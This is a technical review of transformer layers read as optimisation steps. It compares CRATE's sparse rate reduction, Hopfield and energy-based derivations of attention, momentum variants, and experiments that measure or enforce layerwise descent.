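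Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*, remove the feed-forward part but keep sparsity in the objective. They take the expansion term $R(Z)$ out of the layers and use LeJEPA in its place. LeJEPA is a label-free training method that pushes image embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. Bai and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, the coding rate and the covariance-dependent part of the LeJEPA loss have the same optimum. However, the loss acts on the embeddings of many images, whereas $R(Z)$ in CRATE spreads out the tokens of one image. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the embedding matrix and the token matrix can differ. The embeddings can be well spread even if the tokens within each image are nearly identical.

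That leaves $R^c(Z) + \lambda\lVert Z\rVert_1$ for the layers. Bai and colleagues minimise it with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps a second copy $V$ of the tokens. One step compresses $Z$, another makes $V$ sparse, and a third matrix $M$ accumulates their disagreement:

$$Z^{l+1} = (1 - \eta\gamma - \eta\rho)\,Z^l + \eta\gamma\,\mathrm{MSSA}(Z^l) + \eta\rho\,(V^l - M^l),$$

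$$V^{l+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(Z^{l+1} + M^l - \lambda/\rho\big), \qquad M^{l+1} = M^l + Z^{l+1} - V^{l+1}.$$

Here MSSA omits its extra factor of $\gamma$, and $\rho$ sets how strongly the method penalises disagreement. The ReLU solves its part of the problem exactly, without a dictionary. The compression step still uses CRATE's approximate gradient, but restores the linear term that CRATE's layer drops. The three weights in the first formula sum to one, and training must preserve that sum and keep them non-negative, so more weight on attention leaves less for the other two terms.

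This repairs one of CRATE's defects but doesn't prove descent. Standard convergence proofs for ADMM assume a convex objective, and $R^c$ isn't convex. Convergence is hard to prove even for the original objective with labels. *A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had seen gradient ascent on that objective converge at a linear rate but had no formal explanation. The ADMM network has about 31% fewer parameters than a CRATE trained with the same loss and is roughly as accurate, scoring 88.9% against 89.2% on CIFAR-10.

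In *PRISM*, a preliminary report, Huang (2026) proposes a different objective for text: the coding rate of a signal subspace minus a multiple of the coding rate of a noise subspace. The resulting layer adds attention within the signal subspace and subtracts attention within the noise subspace. Huang cites CRATE for the softmax, but the signs don't match, because CRATE adds attention to lower a coding rate and Huang's layer adds it to raise one.

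## Other objectives that also yield attention

All the derivations so far start from a coding rate. Softmax attention can also be derived, more or less exactly, from objectives unrelated to compression, and one of these derivations predates CRATE by three years.

### Attention as memory retrieval

A Hopfield network is a model of associative memory. It stores a set of patterns, takes a damaged or partial pattern as a cue, and recovers the original by repeatedly lowering an energy. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended this model to continuous vectors. If the columns $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of $X$ are the stored patterns and $\xi$ is the current state, their energy is, up to a constant,

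$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i \exp(\beta\,x_i^\top \xi) + \tfrac12\lVert\xi\rVert^2.$$

The log-sum-exp in the first term is a smooth version of the maximum, so that term is low when $\xi$ has a large inner product with at least one stored pattern. The other term stops $\xi$ from growing without limit, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the network chooses between patterns. The gradient of log-sum-exp is a softmax, so

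$$\nabla E(\xi) = \xi - X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top\xi).$$

A gradient step of size 1 cancels $\xi$ and leaves $\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi)$. This is attention with one query, $\xi$, and the stored patterns as both keys and values.

A step this long would normally need justification, but here it never increases $E$. The log-sum-exp term enters with a minus sign, so it is concave and lies below its tangent at the current state. Replacing the term with that tangent gives a quadratic that lies above $E$, touches it at $\xi$, and has its minimum at $\xi^{\text{new}}$. Ramsauer and colleagues also prove that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the dimension. If a pattern is well separated from the others, a single update retrieves it almost perfectly, which suits a transformer because each layer runs only once.

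Ramsauer and colleagues match a real attention head by applying a key matrix to the patterns and a query matrix to the state, then multiplying the result by a value matrix, a step that does not come from the energy. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) states the exact match only for a single head with identity projection matrices.

A more serious limitation is that the stored patterns must stay fixed. In self-attention, each token is both a query and a key for the other tokens, so the patterns move along with the queries. Each token takes a step to lower an energy defined by the other tokens' old positions, but those tokens move in the same step, which changes the energy. A single function for the whole token matrix has to account for each token's role as both query and key.

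### Tokens that are both query and key

Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, start from such a function. For one head with keys $k_i = W^K\bar z_i$ and queries $q_j = W^Q\bar z_j$, where $\bar z_i$ is the normalised token, their attention energy is

$$E^{\text{att}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j \log \sum_{i\neq j}\exp(\beta\,k_i^\top q_j).$$

It is low when every token's query lines up with the key of at least one other token. Let $A_{ij}$ be the softmax weight that token $j$ gives to token $i$. Raising the score $k_i^\top q_j$ by a small amount lowers the energy by $A_{ij}$ times that amount. Token $a$ appears in these scores in two ways: in $k_i^\top q_a$ as the query, and in $k_a^\top q_j$ as the key. The chain rule therefore gives

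$$-\frac{\partial E^{\text{att}}}{\partial \bar z_a} = \underbrace{(W^Q)^\top\sum_{i\ne a} A_{ia}\,k_i}_{\text{query part}} \;+\; \underbrace{(W^K)^\top\sum_{j\ne a} A_{aj}\,q_j}_{\text{key part}}.$$

The query part is ordinary attention, except that $(W^Q)^\top W^K$ replaces the independent value and output matrices. Standard transformers and CRATE's MSSA lack the key part, which moves token $a$ according to how much the other tokens attend to it, with weights that need not sum to one.

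Leaving out the key part can reverse the direction of the step. Take two tokens, both at $(1, 0)$, with no LayerNorm and

$$(W^Q)^\top W^K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each token can attend only to the other, so all the weights are 1. The query part is $(0, 1)$ and the key part is $(0, -2)$. With a step size of 0.1, the full gradient moves both tokens to $(1, -0.1)$ and lowers the energy from 0 to $-0.2$. The query part alone moves them to $(1, 0.1)$ and raises the energy to $0.2$.

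Hoover and colleagues keep the key part, which doubles the computation for attention. In place of the feed-forward part they use a second energy,

$$E^{\text{HN}} = -\sum_i\sum_\mu G(\xi_\mu^\top \bar z_i), \qquad G' = \sigma,$$

where the learned vectors $\xi_\mu$ act as memories of typical image patches. Its negative gradient is a feed-forward network whose output matrix is the transpose of its input matrix. The block applies both gradients in parallel, and the network runs this one block repeatedly with the same weights, so every step uses the same energy.

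LayerNorm needs separate treatment because the energy depends on the normalised tokens, while the update moves the unnormalised ones. Hoover and colleagues show that their LayerNorm, which has one learned scale for all coordinates, is the gradient of a convex function. The update therefore never points more than 90 degrees from downhill, so the energy cannot rise in continuous time. This is less certain with discrete steps. A step size of 1, as in an ordinary transformer, "noticeably degrades" the descent, so they used 0.1.

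On ImageNet, they hid about half the patches of each image and ran the block 12 times. It restored textures such as dog fur well but had trouble with larger structures, and in one picture it failed to restore both of a dog's eyes. They also tested the design on finding anomalous accounts and reviews in networks, where it was usually the best method or close to it. For three of the four data sets, though, they chose a single pass through the block, so those results are little evidence that settling into an energy minimum helps.

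### Squared distances between tokens

Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, wanted an energy for the whole block, including the feed-forward part. For attention they use

$$E_1(Z) = -\sum_{i,j}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2\big) + \tfrac12\sum_i\lVert z_i\rVert^2.$$

The first sum pulls nearby tokens together and barely affects distant ones. As a function of the squared distance, each of its terms is concave, so the tangent again gives an upper bound. The bound is a weighted sum of squared distances, with weights $\gamma_{ij} = \exp(-\tfrac12\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2)$. A gradient step on it, with each token's step divided by the sum of that token's weights, moves every token to a weighted average:

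$$z_i \;\to\; \frac{\sum_j \gamma_{ij}\,z_j}{\sum_j\gamma_{ij}}, \qquad \gamma_{ij} = e^{z_i^\top z_j}\,e^{-\lVert z_i\rVert^2/2}\,e^{-\lVert z_j\rVert^2/2}.$$

The factor with $\lVert z_i\rVert$ cancels. If all tokens have the same length, the factor with $\lVert z_j\rVert$ also cancels, leaving exactly a softmax of inner products. The key part needs no separate treatment here because it equals the query part, since $\gamma_{ij} = \gamma_{ji}$.

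Yang and colleagues state that this update never raises $E_1$. This is true when all tokens have equal length, because their average cannot be longer than they are. It can fail when lengths differ, because the averaging does not account for the length penalty. For example, with one token at 50 and ten at 51 on a line, the update raises $E_1$ by about 6.

With learned weights, the scores become $z_i^\top W z_j$, where $W$ must be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. For the feed-forward part, Yang and colleagues add a quadratic function whose gradient step multiplies each token by a symmetric matrix. They also require all entries to be non-negative, and the proximal step for that constraint is a ReLU.

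As in CRATE, the two steps lower different functions, so each can undo some of the other's progress. For example, the sum of $\tfrac12(y-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(y+1)^2$ is lowest at $y = 0$. Starting there, a gradient step of size 0.5 on the first function moves $y$ to 0.5, and the same size step on the second moves it to $-0.25$, where the sum is higher than at the start. Repeating the pair of steps brings $y$ to $-\tfrac13$ instead of 0. For convex functions, Yang and colleagues prove that alternating steps lower the sum as long as the tokens are far enough from the optimum. Nearer the optimum, the sum may fluctuate, and smaller steps shrink the region where this can happen.

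Yang and colleagues also built 12-layer networks to this pattern and found that the energy fell from layer to layer on average. These networks had symmetric weights, which ordinary transformers do not need. They point out that symmetric networks can imitate asymmetric ones if the token vectors are longer, and that shared weights can imitate separate weights for each layer. But the energy is then a function of the longer vectors, not of the tokens in the original network.

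### Interaction, potential and momentum

Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2026), in *YuriiFormer*, divide the objective differently. An interaction energy covers pairs of tokens, and a potential energy covers each token separately:

$$\mathcal E(Z) = \sum_{i,j} e^{z_i^\top z_j}, \qquad \mathcal F(Z) = \sum_i \sum_m v(z_{im}), \qquad v' = \sigma,$$

where $z_{im}$ is the $m$-th entry of token $i$. The ordinary gradient of $\mathcal E$ with respect to $z_i$ is $2\sum_j e^{z_i^\top z_j}z_j$. The factor of 2 comes from the query and key parts, which are equal because no learned matrices distinguish them. Dividing each token's gradient by its own sum, $\sum_j e^{z_i^\top z_j}$, then gives softmax attention (up to the factor of 2). Mathematicians describe this division as a change of metric, meaning that the way of measuring distance depends on where the tokens are. It changes the length of each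 token's step but not its direction.

To obtain the standard block, Zimin and colleagues use learned query and key matrices to change the coordinates inside the scores, and a learned value matrix to transform the result. They place no restrictions on these matrices, so their derivation is the most general of the four, but it does not guarantee descent. The block increases $\mathcal E$ with identity matrices and decreases it with a value matrix of $-I$. They do not claim that a transformer consistently minimises or maximises a fixed energy, and they treat optimisation algorithms as "design analogies rather than literal solvers".

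The analogy did lead them to a new architecture. If attention followed by a feed-forward part resembles plain gradient descent, then one can try a faster optimiser. They chose Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which builds up speed over successive steps and evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current point. The network carries a velocity matrix $S$ alongside the tokens, and its attention half becomes

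$$\hat Z = Z + \mu S, \qquad S' = \nu S + \eta\,\mathrm{Attn}(\hat Z), \qquad Z' = Z + S'.$$

The feed-forward half follows the same pattern, and $\mu$, $\nu$ and $\eta$ are learned during training. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, this look-ahead momentum lowered the best validation loss from 2.990 to 2.920 with 12 layers and from 2.758 to 2.702 with 24. An older form of momentum that doesn't look ahead did almost as well, at 2.925 and 2.705.

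Zimin and colleagues describe the models as equal in size, but the accelerated ones also learn a second table of token embeddings for the initial velocity. This adds 38.6 million parameters to the smaller model's 124 million. Part of the gain may come from that table, or from the extra path for information between layers, rather than from anything specific to optimisation. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) builds further architectures from the same pair of energies and calls their sum a "surrogate" energy, which seems accurate.

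### Testing whether an update is a gradient

These derivations restrict or reinterpret the weights because an unrestricted attention update usually has an asymmetric Jacobian and so is not a gradient. The Jacobian of a gradient is symmetric because its entries are second derivatives, which do not depend on the order of differentiation.

The linear update $U(z) = Mz$ has Jacobian $M$, so it is the negative gradient of some function $f$ only if $M$ is symmetric. In that case, $f(z) = -\tfrac12 z^\top M z$ works. Yang and colleagues note that the gradient of $z^\top M z$ is $(M + M^\top)z$, so the gradient of a quadratic function cannot reproduce the antisymmetric part of $M$.

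An update that fails the test may still lower some function. The matrix on the left below moves points inwards along a spiral, so $\lVert z\rVert^2$ falls although the update is not a gradient. The one on the right produces pure rotation:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

In continuous time, rotation returns each point to where it started, so no function can strictly decrease along the motion. This holds whether or not the motion follows the function's gradient, and however one measures distance. But the argument requires a closed orbit, which discrete steps may not have. A step of size $h$ in the direction of rotation leaves the circle and lengthens the vector by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + h^2}$, so $-\lVert z\rVert^2$ decreases at every step.

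In a single standard attention head with independent matrices and no LayerNorm, if every token equals $z$, every weighted average is also $z$, and the head adds $W^O W^V z$ to each token. This update is a gradient only if $W^O W^V$ is symmetric, and nothing in a standard transformer makes it symmetric. If $W^O W^V$ is the rotation matrix above, the continuous-time version of the head moves identical tokens in circles forever, so it has no strictly falling energy.

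Symmetric weight matrices are not enough either, because the softmax normalises each query's attention weights separately. Suppose all the matrices are the identity and there are two one-dimensional tokens, at 2 and 1. Slightly increasing the first token changes the second's update by 0.93 per unit, while slightly increasing the second changes the first's update by $-0.09$ per unit. A symmetric Jacobian would require these rates to be equal.

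*Sinkformers* (2021) proves the corresponding result for continuous distributions of tokens. Softmax attention isn't a gradient flow in the usual sense, even when the key-query product is symmetric and equal to minus the value matrix. Under the same condition, removing the normalisation makes attention a gradient flow, as does rescaling rows and columns in turn until each row and column sums to one.

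Softmax attention also becomes a gradient system if the metric can depend on the tokens, as *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics* (2026) describes. *SympFormer* (2026) uses a similar construction to derive an accelerated form of attention. The mathematics is sound, but it makes "gradient" a weaker claim. Whenever an update points less than 90 degrees from downhill on $f$, some positive definite matrix turns the negative gradient into that update. If the metric can vary freely from point to point, calling the update a gradient of $f$ in some metric therefore means little more than that $f$ falls.

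### One attention step, several falling functions

If a block matched $-h\nabla f$ exactly for every input, with a known step size and the ordinary metric, then $f$ would be determined up to a constant. The derivations of attention all relax these conditions by holding the keys fixed, restricting the weights, changing the metric or dropping terms, so several objectives can fit the same block.

The table gives the values of four functions before an attention step, after it, and after rescaling both tokens to length 1. The example uses two tokens of length 1 at right angles, and one attention head with identity matrices, unscaled scores and a skip weight of one. Each token attends to itself with weight 0.73 and to the other with weight 0.27, so $(1, 0)$ moves to $(1.73, 0.27)$ and $(0, 1)$ to $(0.27, 1.73)$. Lower values are better for all four functions, so the interaction energy is negated.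 The attention energy includes each token's score for itself, as in Hoover and colleagues' ImageNet model.

| Function | Before | After the step | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction energy, negated | −7.44 | −48.1 | −8.15 |
| Attention energy of the Energy Transformer | −2.63 | −6.36 | −2.81 |
| $E_1$ of Yang and colleagues | −1.74 | 0.83 | −2.00 |
| CRATE's compression term $R^c$, with $\gamma = 1$ | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0.68 |

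After rescaling, all four functions are lower than before because the step brings the two tokens closer together in direction. Someone who measured only $R^c$ on normalised tokens could report that attention compresses, and someone who measured only the interaction energy could report that it makes tokens attract each other. Both measurements would be correct, but neither would show that the layer follows one function rather than the other.

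Without rescaling, two of the functions fall and two rise, so researchers can use this case to distinguish between them. To identify a trained network's objective, they would need to look for many such disagreements using the network's trained weights. Even a close resemblance between formulas isn't enough to identify the objective, because several objectives share that resemblance.

### Objectives chosen in advance

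In the longer CRATE paper, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that attention has several competing interpretations, but argue that Yang and colleagues and Hoover and colleagues each reverse-engineered an objective from an existing architecture. They say such objectives are usually "highly complex and not interpretable", and that it remains unclear what an optimal set of tokens would look like. Yu and colleagues instead start with a statement of what a good representation is and derive the CRATE layer from it.

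This criticism has some force against Yang and colleagues, who acknowledge that they made very specific choices to reproduce the transformer as closely as possible. They use an exponential in $E_1$ because it produces a softmax, and they show that a logarithm in its place would produce a different kind of attention. But putting every token at zero minimises $E_1$. Nobody would want that result, and for their trained networks Yang and colleagues changed the penalty to keep tokens near their inputs. An objective that needs this sort of fix is a poor account of what a representation is for. Sparse rate reduction does better here, since its expansion term favours variety among the tokens.

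The reply is weaker against Hoover and colleagues. They start from an energy for filling in missing patches and accept the resulting changes to attention, including the extra part involving the keys. They contrast their method with that of Yang and colleagues on this point. They clearly had attention in mind from the start, though, and they describe the block's operations as "carefully engineered" to have a global energy. Still, Hoover and colleagues can display the learned memories as image patches, and their two energies are no more complex than a difference of log-determinants with a sparsity penalty.

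CRATE's derivation also involves some reverse engineering. Yu and colleagues chose the objective in advance, but they adjusted the optimisation step to fit the architecture, much as Yang and colleagues adjusted the objective. The softmax, the missing linear term and the free output matrix do not follow from CRATE's objective. These changes make the layer look more like a standard transformer than the exact gradient step does.

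An objective chosen in advance is a better hypothesis because there is less opportunity to fit it to the answer. An interpretable objective is also more useful if it turns out to be right. But neither advantage is evidence that a trained network lowers the objective.

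## Do the layers lower the objective when it is measured?

Two research groups have measured CRATE's objective layer by layer, and their results seem to conflict. One found that the layers compress their tokens and do so better after training. The other found that the attention step does the opposite and that training makes the objective worse. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group chose to compare.

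### Compression and sparsity across layers

Yu and colleagues passed 1,000 ImageNet images through a trained CRATE-Small. In each layer, they measured the compression term $R^c$ after the attention step and the share of nonzero entries in the token matrix after the ISTA step. Averaged over the images, both fell with depth "in most cases". The Tiny, Base and Large networks gave similar curves, and networks with more layers tended to do better. Untrained networks did not lower the two measures effectively, but the decline became much clearer during training. Buchanan and colleagues describe the result more strongly in their textbook, writing that each layer "consistently decreases" both measures.

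One exception was the last layer, where the share of nonzero entries rose. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the linear classifier that follows, which has to mix features to predict a class. Another plausible explanation is that the loss depends on the last layer's output only through the class token, so training does not favor a final dictionary that suits the image patches, which supply nearly all the entries in the count.

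These curves are evidence for claim (b), because the training loss rewards only correct classification and did not force the tokens to become sparser through the layers. But the curves cover only two of the objective's three terms, and a network could minimize both by setting every token to zero. The third, the expansion term $R(Z)$, is meant to prevent that. Yu and colleagues also report that the token matrices look closer to low-rank in later layers, which suggests that $R(Z)$ may be falling too. A fall in $R(Z)$ would work against lowering the objective.

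The compression curve has a further problem, which is easier to see in the longer CRATE paper because its notation includes the subspaces. Each point on the curve is $R^c(Y^l; U^l)$, the attention output of layer $l$ scored with that layer's own subspaces. Between one point and the next, three things change:

$$\begin{aligned}
R^c(Y^{l+1};U^{l+1}) - R^c(Y^l;U^l) ={}& \underbrace{R^c(Z^{l+1};U^l) - R^c(Y^l;U^l)}_{\text{ISTA step}}\\
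&+ \underbrace{R^c(Z^{l+1};U^{l+1}) - R^c(Z^{l+1};U^l)}_{\text{new subspaces}}\\
&+ \underbrace{R^c(Y^{l+1};U^{l+1}) - R^c(Z^{l+1};U^{l+1})}_{\text{attention step}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The derivation of attention concerns only the last difference, and the curve can fall even if that difference is positive in every layer. For example, take a single singular value of 1 and $\gamma = 1$. Suppose attention increases the singular value to 1.2, the ISTA step shrinks it to 0.8, and the next attention step increases it to 0.96. Both attention steps raise $R^c$, but the curve falls from 0.45 after the first to 0.33 after the second.

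New subspaces can also lower the curve by themselves. For instance, if training makes the columns of $U^l$ shorter in later layers, the projections shrink, and so does any $R^c$ computed from the raw matrices.

### One attention step at a time

Hu and colleagues measured the last of the three differences directly in their simulation with random tokens. The simulation stacked 12 attention steps without an ISTA step. They computed $R^c$ before and after each step with the same random orthonormal subspaces, and it rose at every layer.

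Among the other update rules tested, exact gradient descent lowered $R^c$ across the layers. The Neumann version raised it even with the linear term included, as expected for tokens this large. $R^c$ also rose without the linear term, and it still rose when the softmax was added.

The rise in the softmax version turns out to have a very simple cause. If the Gaussian entries have variance 1, a token's 64 coordinates in each subspace give it a squared length of about 64 there, which is also its score for itself. Its scores for the other tokens scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 8. After the softmax, practically all the weight goes to the token itself, so attention returns each token unchanged and the skip connection adds it to the original. Each layer therefore just doubles the token matrix. This adds about 266 nats to $R^c$ per layer, from a start of roughly 1,000, and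 leaves the arrangement of the tokens exactly as it was. (An exact gradient step would lower $R^c$ by only about 3 nats at the start.)

So the experiment confirms that the step raises $R^c$ when nothing controls the tokens' length. It provides little evidence about a real CRATE model, where LayerNorm would undo the doubling before the next operation, the tokens are not random, and a learned output matrix can reverse the sign.

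### The whole objective, before and after training

Hu and colleagues then tested complete networks, with LayerNorm and the ISTA step included. They trained CRATE and three variants, all in the Tiny configuration, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of small images with 100 classes. At several points during training, they computed the whole objective for each layer's output on the training images, with a weight of 0.1 on the number of nonzero entries and the sign reversed so that lower is better. Before training, the objective fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and rose over the last three. During training, its value increased at every layer in all four networks, except at a few late layers in one of them.

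Hu and colleagues think the first result partly confirms that the architecture works as its designers intended. They suspect that the ReLU in the ISTA step compresses the tokens even though the attention step doesn't. To explain the second result, they suggest that an untrained network compresses too much and discards useful information, and that training raises the objective to recover it. This explanation is plausible, but the curves alone can't establish it.

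The three terms of the objective also differ greatly in size. If half of the 75,264 entries in a 384 by 196 token matrix are nonzero, the sparsity term is about 3,800. For random Gaussian tokens, $R^c - R$ is only about 250, and changing the share of nonzero entries by about three percentage points would shift the sum by as much. The curves therefore probably show mostly sparsity. That would help explain why all four networks gave similar curves, although one subtracts the attention term that the others add. If the sign of the attention step hardly affects a curve, the curve is poor evidence about what attention does.

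### Why the measurements disagree

The experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| | Trained CRATE | Attention-only test | Full CIFAR networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | $R^c$ and sparsity, separately | $R^c$ | All three terms, added up |
| Comparison | One layer with the next | Before and after one step | One layer with the next, and one epoch with another |
| Subspaces | Each layer's own | The same before and after | Each layer's own |
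| Input | 1,000 ImageNet images | Gaussian noise | CIFAR training images |
| Result | Both improve in most layers, more so after training | Worsens at every layer | Improves over nine layers before training, then worsens with training |

The first two results are compatible, because the ISTA step and the change of subspaces can lower $R^c$ by more than attention raises it.

The two findings about training are also compatible, because Yu and colleagues looked at how far the objective falls from the first layer to the last, while Hu and colleagues looked at how high it is at each layer. Suppose the objective goes from 10 to 8 across an untrained network and from 20 to 12 across the trained one. Training has then made the drop four times as large, but the objective is higher, and therefore worse, at every layer.

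The results for untrained networks are harder to reconcile. Yu and colleagues found little progress in either term, while Hu and colleagues found almost steady progress over nine layers. The data differ, and the network sizes may too. The two groups may also have judged similar curves differently, since "effectively" doesn't specify an amount. But if the CIFAR curves mostly show sparsity, the groups seem to disagree about sparsity.

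A shared test would need to make every measurement on the same trained network and the same images. It would record all three terms separately at three points in each layer: before attention, after attention and after the ISTA step. It would score all three points with the same subspaces, then score the last point again with the next layer's subspaces, which would give the three differences in the formula above. The test would also need orthonormal versions of the learned bases, so that shorter columns aren't mistaken for compression.

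The test should report $R^c$ both with and without rescaling the tokens to a fixed length. Measuring $R^c$ in random subspaces of the same dimension would be a useful control. If it falls just as much there, the layer is compressing its tokens in general, and the learned subspaces have no special role. Reporting the fraction of images on which each step lowers the objective would also help, because an average over 1,000 images can fall while the value rises for many of them.

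Finally, the experimenters would have to decide in advance which direction counts as success. *Hyper-SET* (2025) derives a transformer layer from an energy with nearly the opposite aim to CRATE's, which is to enrich the information in the subspaces and remove redundancy from the full space. Under that account, a rise in $R^c$ together with a fall in $R$ would be roughly the intended result. (*Hyper-SET* also requires the projected tokens to have a fixed length, which removes the ambiguity about length from its objective.)

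### Does following the objective more closely help?

Hu and colleagues also compared the accuracy of their four networks, which differ only in the attention step. The literal version uses the subspace bases as its output matrix. The sign-corrected version does the same but subtracts the attention term. The transposed version replaces the output matrix $[U_1, \dots, U_K]$ with its transpose, which the derivation does not justify. The fourth network is CRATE as built.

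| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal derivation | 3.94M | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| Sign-corrected | 3.94M | 81.52% | 55.11% |
| Transposed | 3.94M | 85.49% | 60.59% |
| CRATE as built | 5.71M | 86.67% | 62.40% |

Hu and colleagues take the second row to suggest that following the objective more faithfully improves performance. The gain is large, especially on CIFAR-100, but two other networks in their appendix make this interpretation doubtful. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 80.73% with a fixed random output matrix, almost as good as with the corrected sign, and 83.18% with the identity matrix, better than both. Neither matrix is related to compression. It seems that the literal version is unusually bad and most changes to it help. The two most accurate networks in the table also depart from the derivation, which Hu and colleagues list as a limitation of their study.

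They also looked for a link between the objective and generalisation. They trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the batch size, learning rate, width, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and choice of variant. They trained each network until its training loss reached 0.01, then compared the objective, averaged over the layers, with the generalisation gap, which is the validation loss minus the training loss.

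Among the networks of width 384, Kendall's rank correlation between the two was 0.445. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs that both quantities rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so ranking networks by the objective gave the correct order for about 72% of pairs. This was the highest correlation of any measure tested, though the inverse of the classification margin was close, at 0.415. At width 768, the correlation for the objective was 0.407. At width 384, the coefficient was 0.714 when only the variant changed and −0.067 when only the batch size changed, so much of the overall correlation may come from differences between the four variants.

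Hu and colleagues sometimes call this relationship causal, but a correlation across 64 networks can't establish that. They also removed LayerNorm when they computed the measures, although the networks had trained with it. A network can also have a small gap and still predict badly. An untrained network has a low value of the objective and almost no gap, because it does equally badly on training and validation images. The objective can therefore get worse during training and still correlate with the gap among trained networks.

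Adding the objective to the training loss is a better test of whether lowering it improves accuracy. Hu and colleagues did this with a small weight, 0.001, and blocked the gradient so that the penalty on a layer could change only that layer's parameters. Penalizing the last layer raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 76.87% to 77.61% for the literal version and from 86.67% to 86.79% for CRATE. CRATE's gain equals 12 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. On CIFAR-100, the largest gain was 1.13 points, again for the literal version, and CRATE gained 0.12 points.

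Accuracy depended on the choice of layer more than one would expect if the objective were generally beneficial. Penalising layer 2 or layer 4 brought CRATE's accuracy to 87.03%, while penalising layer 8 left it at 86.64%. Penalising a randomly chosen layer at each step lowered the accuracy of all four networks by between 1.2 and 1.9 points.

None of this extends directly to standard transformers. Hu and colleagues point out that $R^c$ needs one matrix per head to define that head's subspace, and that a standard head has no such matrix.

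### Training the layers to descend

If ordinary training doesn't produce steady descent, one can demand it. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues, who observed that even unrolled transformers fail to descend steadily after ordinary training, add a constraint for every layer. The function that has to fall is the loss on the task, such as cross-entropy, and no coding rate appears anywhere in the method. If $\Phi_l(X)$ is the output of layer $l$ for input $X$, and $f$ is the task loss, the constraint is

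$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X,\Phi_l(X))\big] \;\le\; (1-\alpha_l)\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(X,\Phi_{l-1}(X))\big] \quad \text{for every } l.$$

With $\alpha_l = 0.1$, each layer must remove at least a tenth of the remaining loss, so 24 layers would leave at most 8% of it. The constraint applies to the average over the data, so the loss on an individual input may still rise at some layers. In a classifier, all layers share one linear readout that turns their output into class probabilities, so that the loss can be computed at intermediate layers.

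Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues train these networks with a primal-dual method. Writing $f_l$ for the average loss at layer $l$, and giving each layer a multiplier $\mu_l \ge 0$, they work with

$$f_L + \sum_l \mu_l\big(f_l - (1-\alpha_l)\,f_{l-1}\big).$$

Training alternates between two updates. One changes the weights to lower this expression. The other raises $\mu_l$ if layer $l$ violates its constraint and lowers it, though never below zero, if the layer satisfies the constraint with slack. The penalty therefore grows if a layer keeps violating its constraint. The video experiments also cap the loss at the first layer, because a network could otherwise satisfy the constraints by starting with a very high loss and reducing it from there.

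They prove that, under certain assumptions, the trained network satisfies each constraint up to a small error with probability $1 - \delta$. They put the probability that all $L$ constraints hold at $(1-\delta)^L$, which is about 29% for $\delta = 0.05$ and 24 layers. Because this probability is low, they also prove that the best loss among the layers still approaches the optimum, up to an error, as the number of layers grows.

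Their clearest example is RoBERTa, a standard 24-layer language model, which they trained to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. After ordinary training, the loss stayed high until the last few layers and spiked at layer 19. With the constraints, the loss fell smoothly across the layers.

The earlier layers of the ordinary network may have computed something useful that its curve doesn't show. Ordinary training fits the readout to the last layer only, so an earlier layer could hold useful information in a form that this readout can't use. The constrained network had to keep its intermediate results readable as well as improve them, so its smoother curve may partly reflect a format shared across layers.

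The practical benefit was robustness to noise. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. As the noise grew beyond the level used in training, the constrained RoBERTa lost accuracy more slowly than the ordinary one. It also did better with uniform noise, and with text that had random characters replaced and random words deleted. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the descent steadier and improved robustness, but reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% at the noise levels used in training.

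They repeated the experiment by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with and without the constraints, to follow instructions. GPT-5 then compared the two versions' answers. With clean inputs, the constrained version won 50% of the comparisons after a correction for answer length. With noise at 1.5 times the standard deviation of the clean embeddings, it won 69.93%.

Other networks gained less or nothing. The effect was weaker on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On text, the constraints made little difference to the unrolled transformer of Yang and colleagues, although its design comes from an explicit energy. Video denoising was tested on nine combinations of three architectures and three data sets. The constrained networks handled unfamiliar noise levels better in five, about equally well in three, and slightly worse in one, which was the same unrolled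 transformer on the Avenue data set. On another data set, constraining that transformer increased the error at low noise and reduced it at high noise.

These experiments show that training can make a network's layers descend the task loss, and that this sometimes helps. They are not evidence for CRATE's account of what layers do, because a network could satisfy all of these constraints while its coding rate rose at every layer. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues state that they use "unrolling" in an unusual sense, for a network that behaves like a descent algorithm on its task, however its architecture was derived.

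One could try the same method on sparse rate reduction, but it would need stronger safeguards. The task loss has a fixed target, the correct answer, whereas $R^c$ depends on subspaces that training can change. A network could meet a descent constraint on $R^c by shrinking its bases from layer to layer without changing the tokens. To prevent this, the bases would have to stay orthonormal, and each constraint would have to compare $R^c$ before and after a step using the same subspaces.

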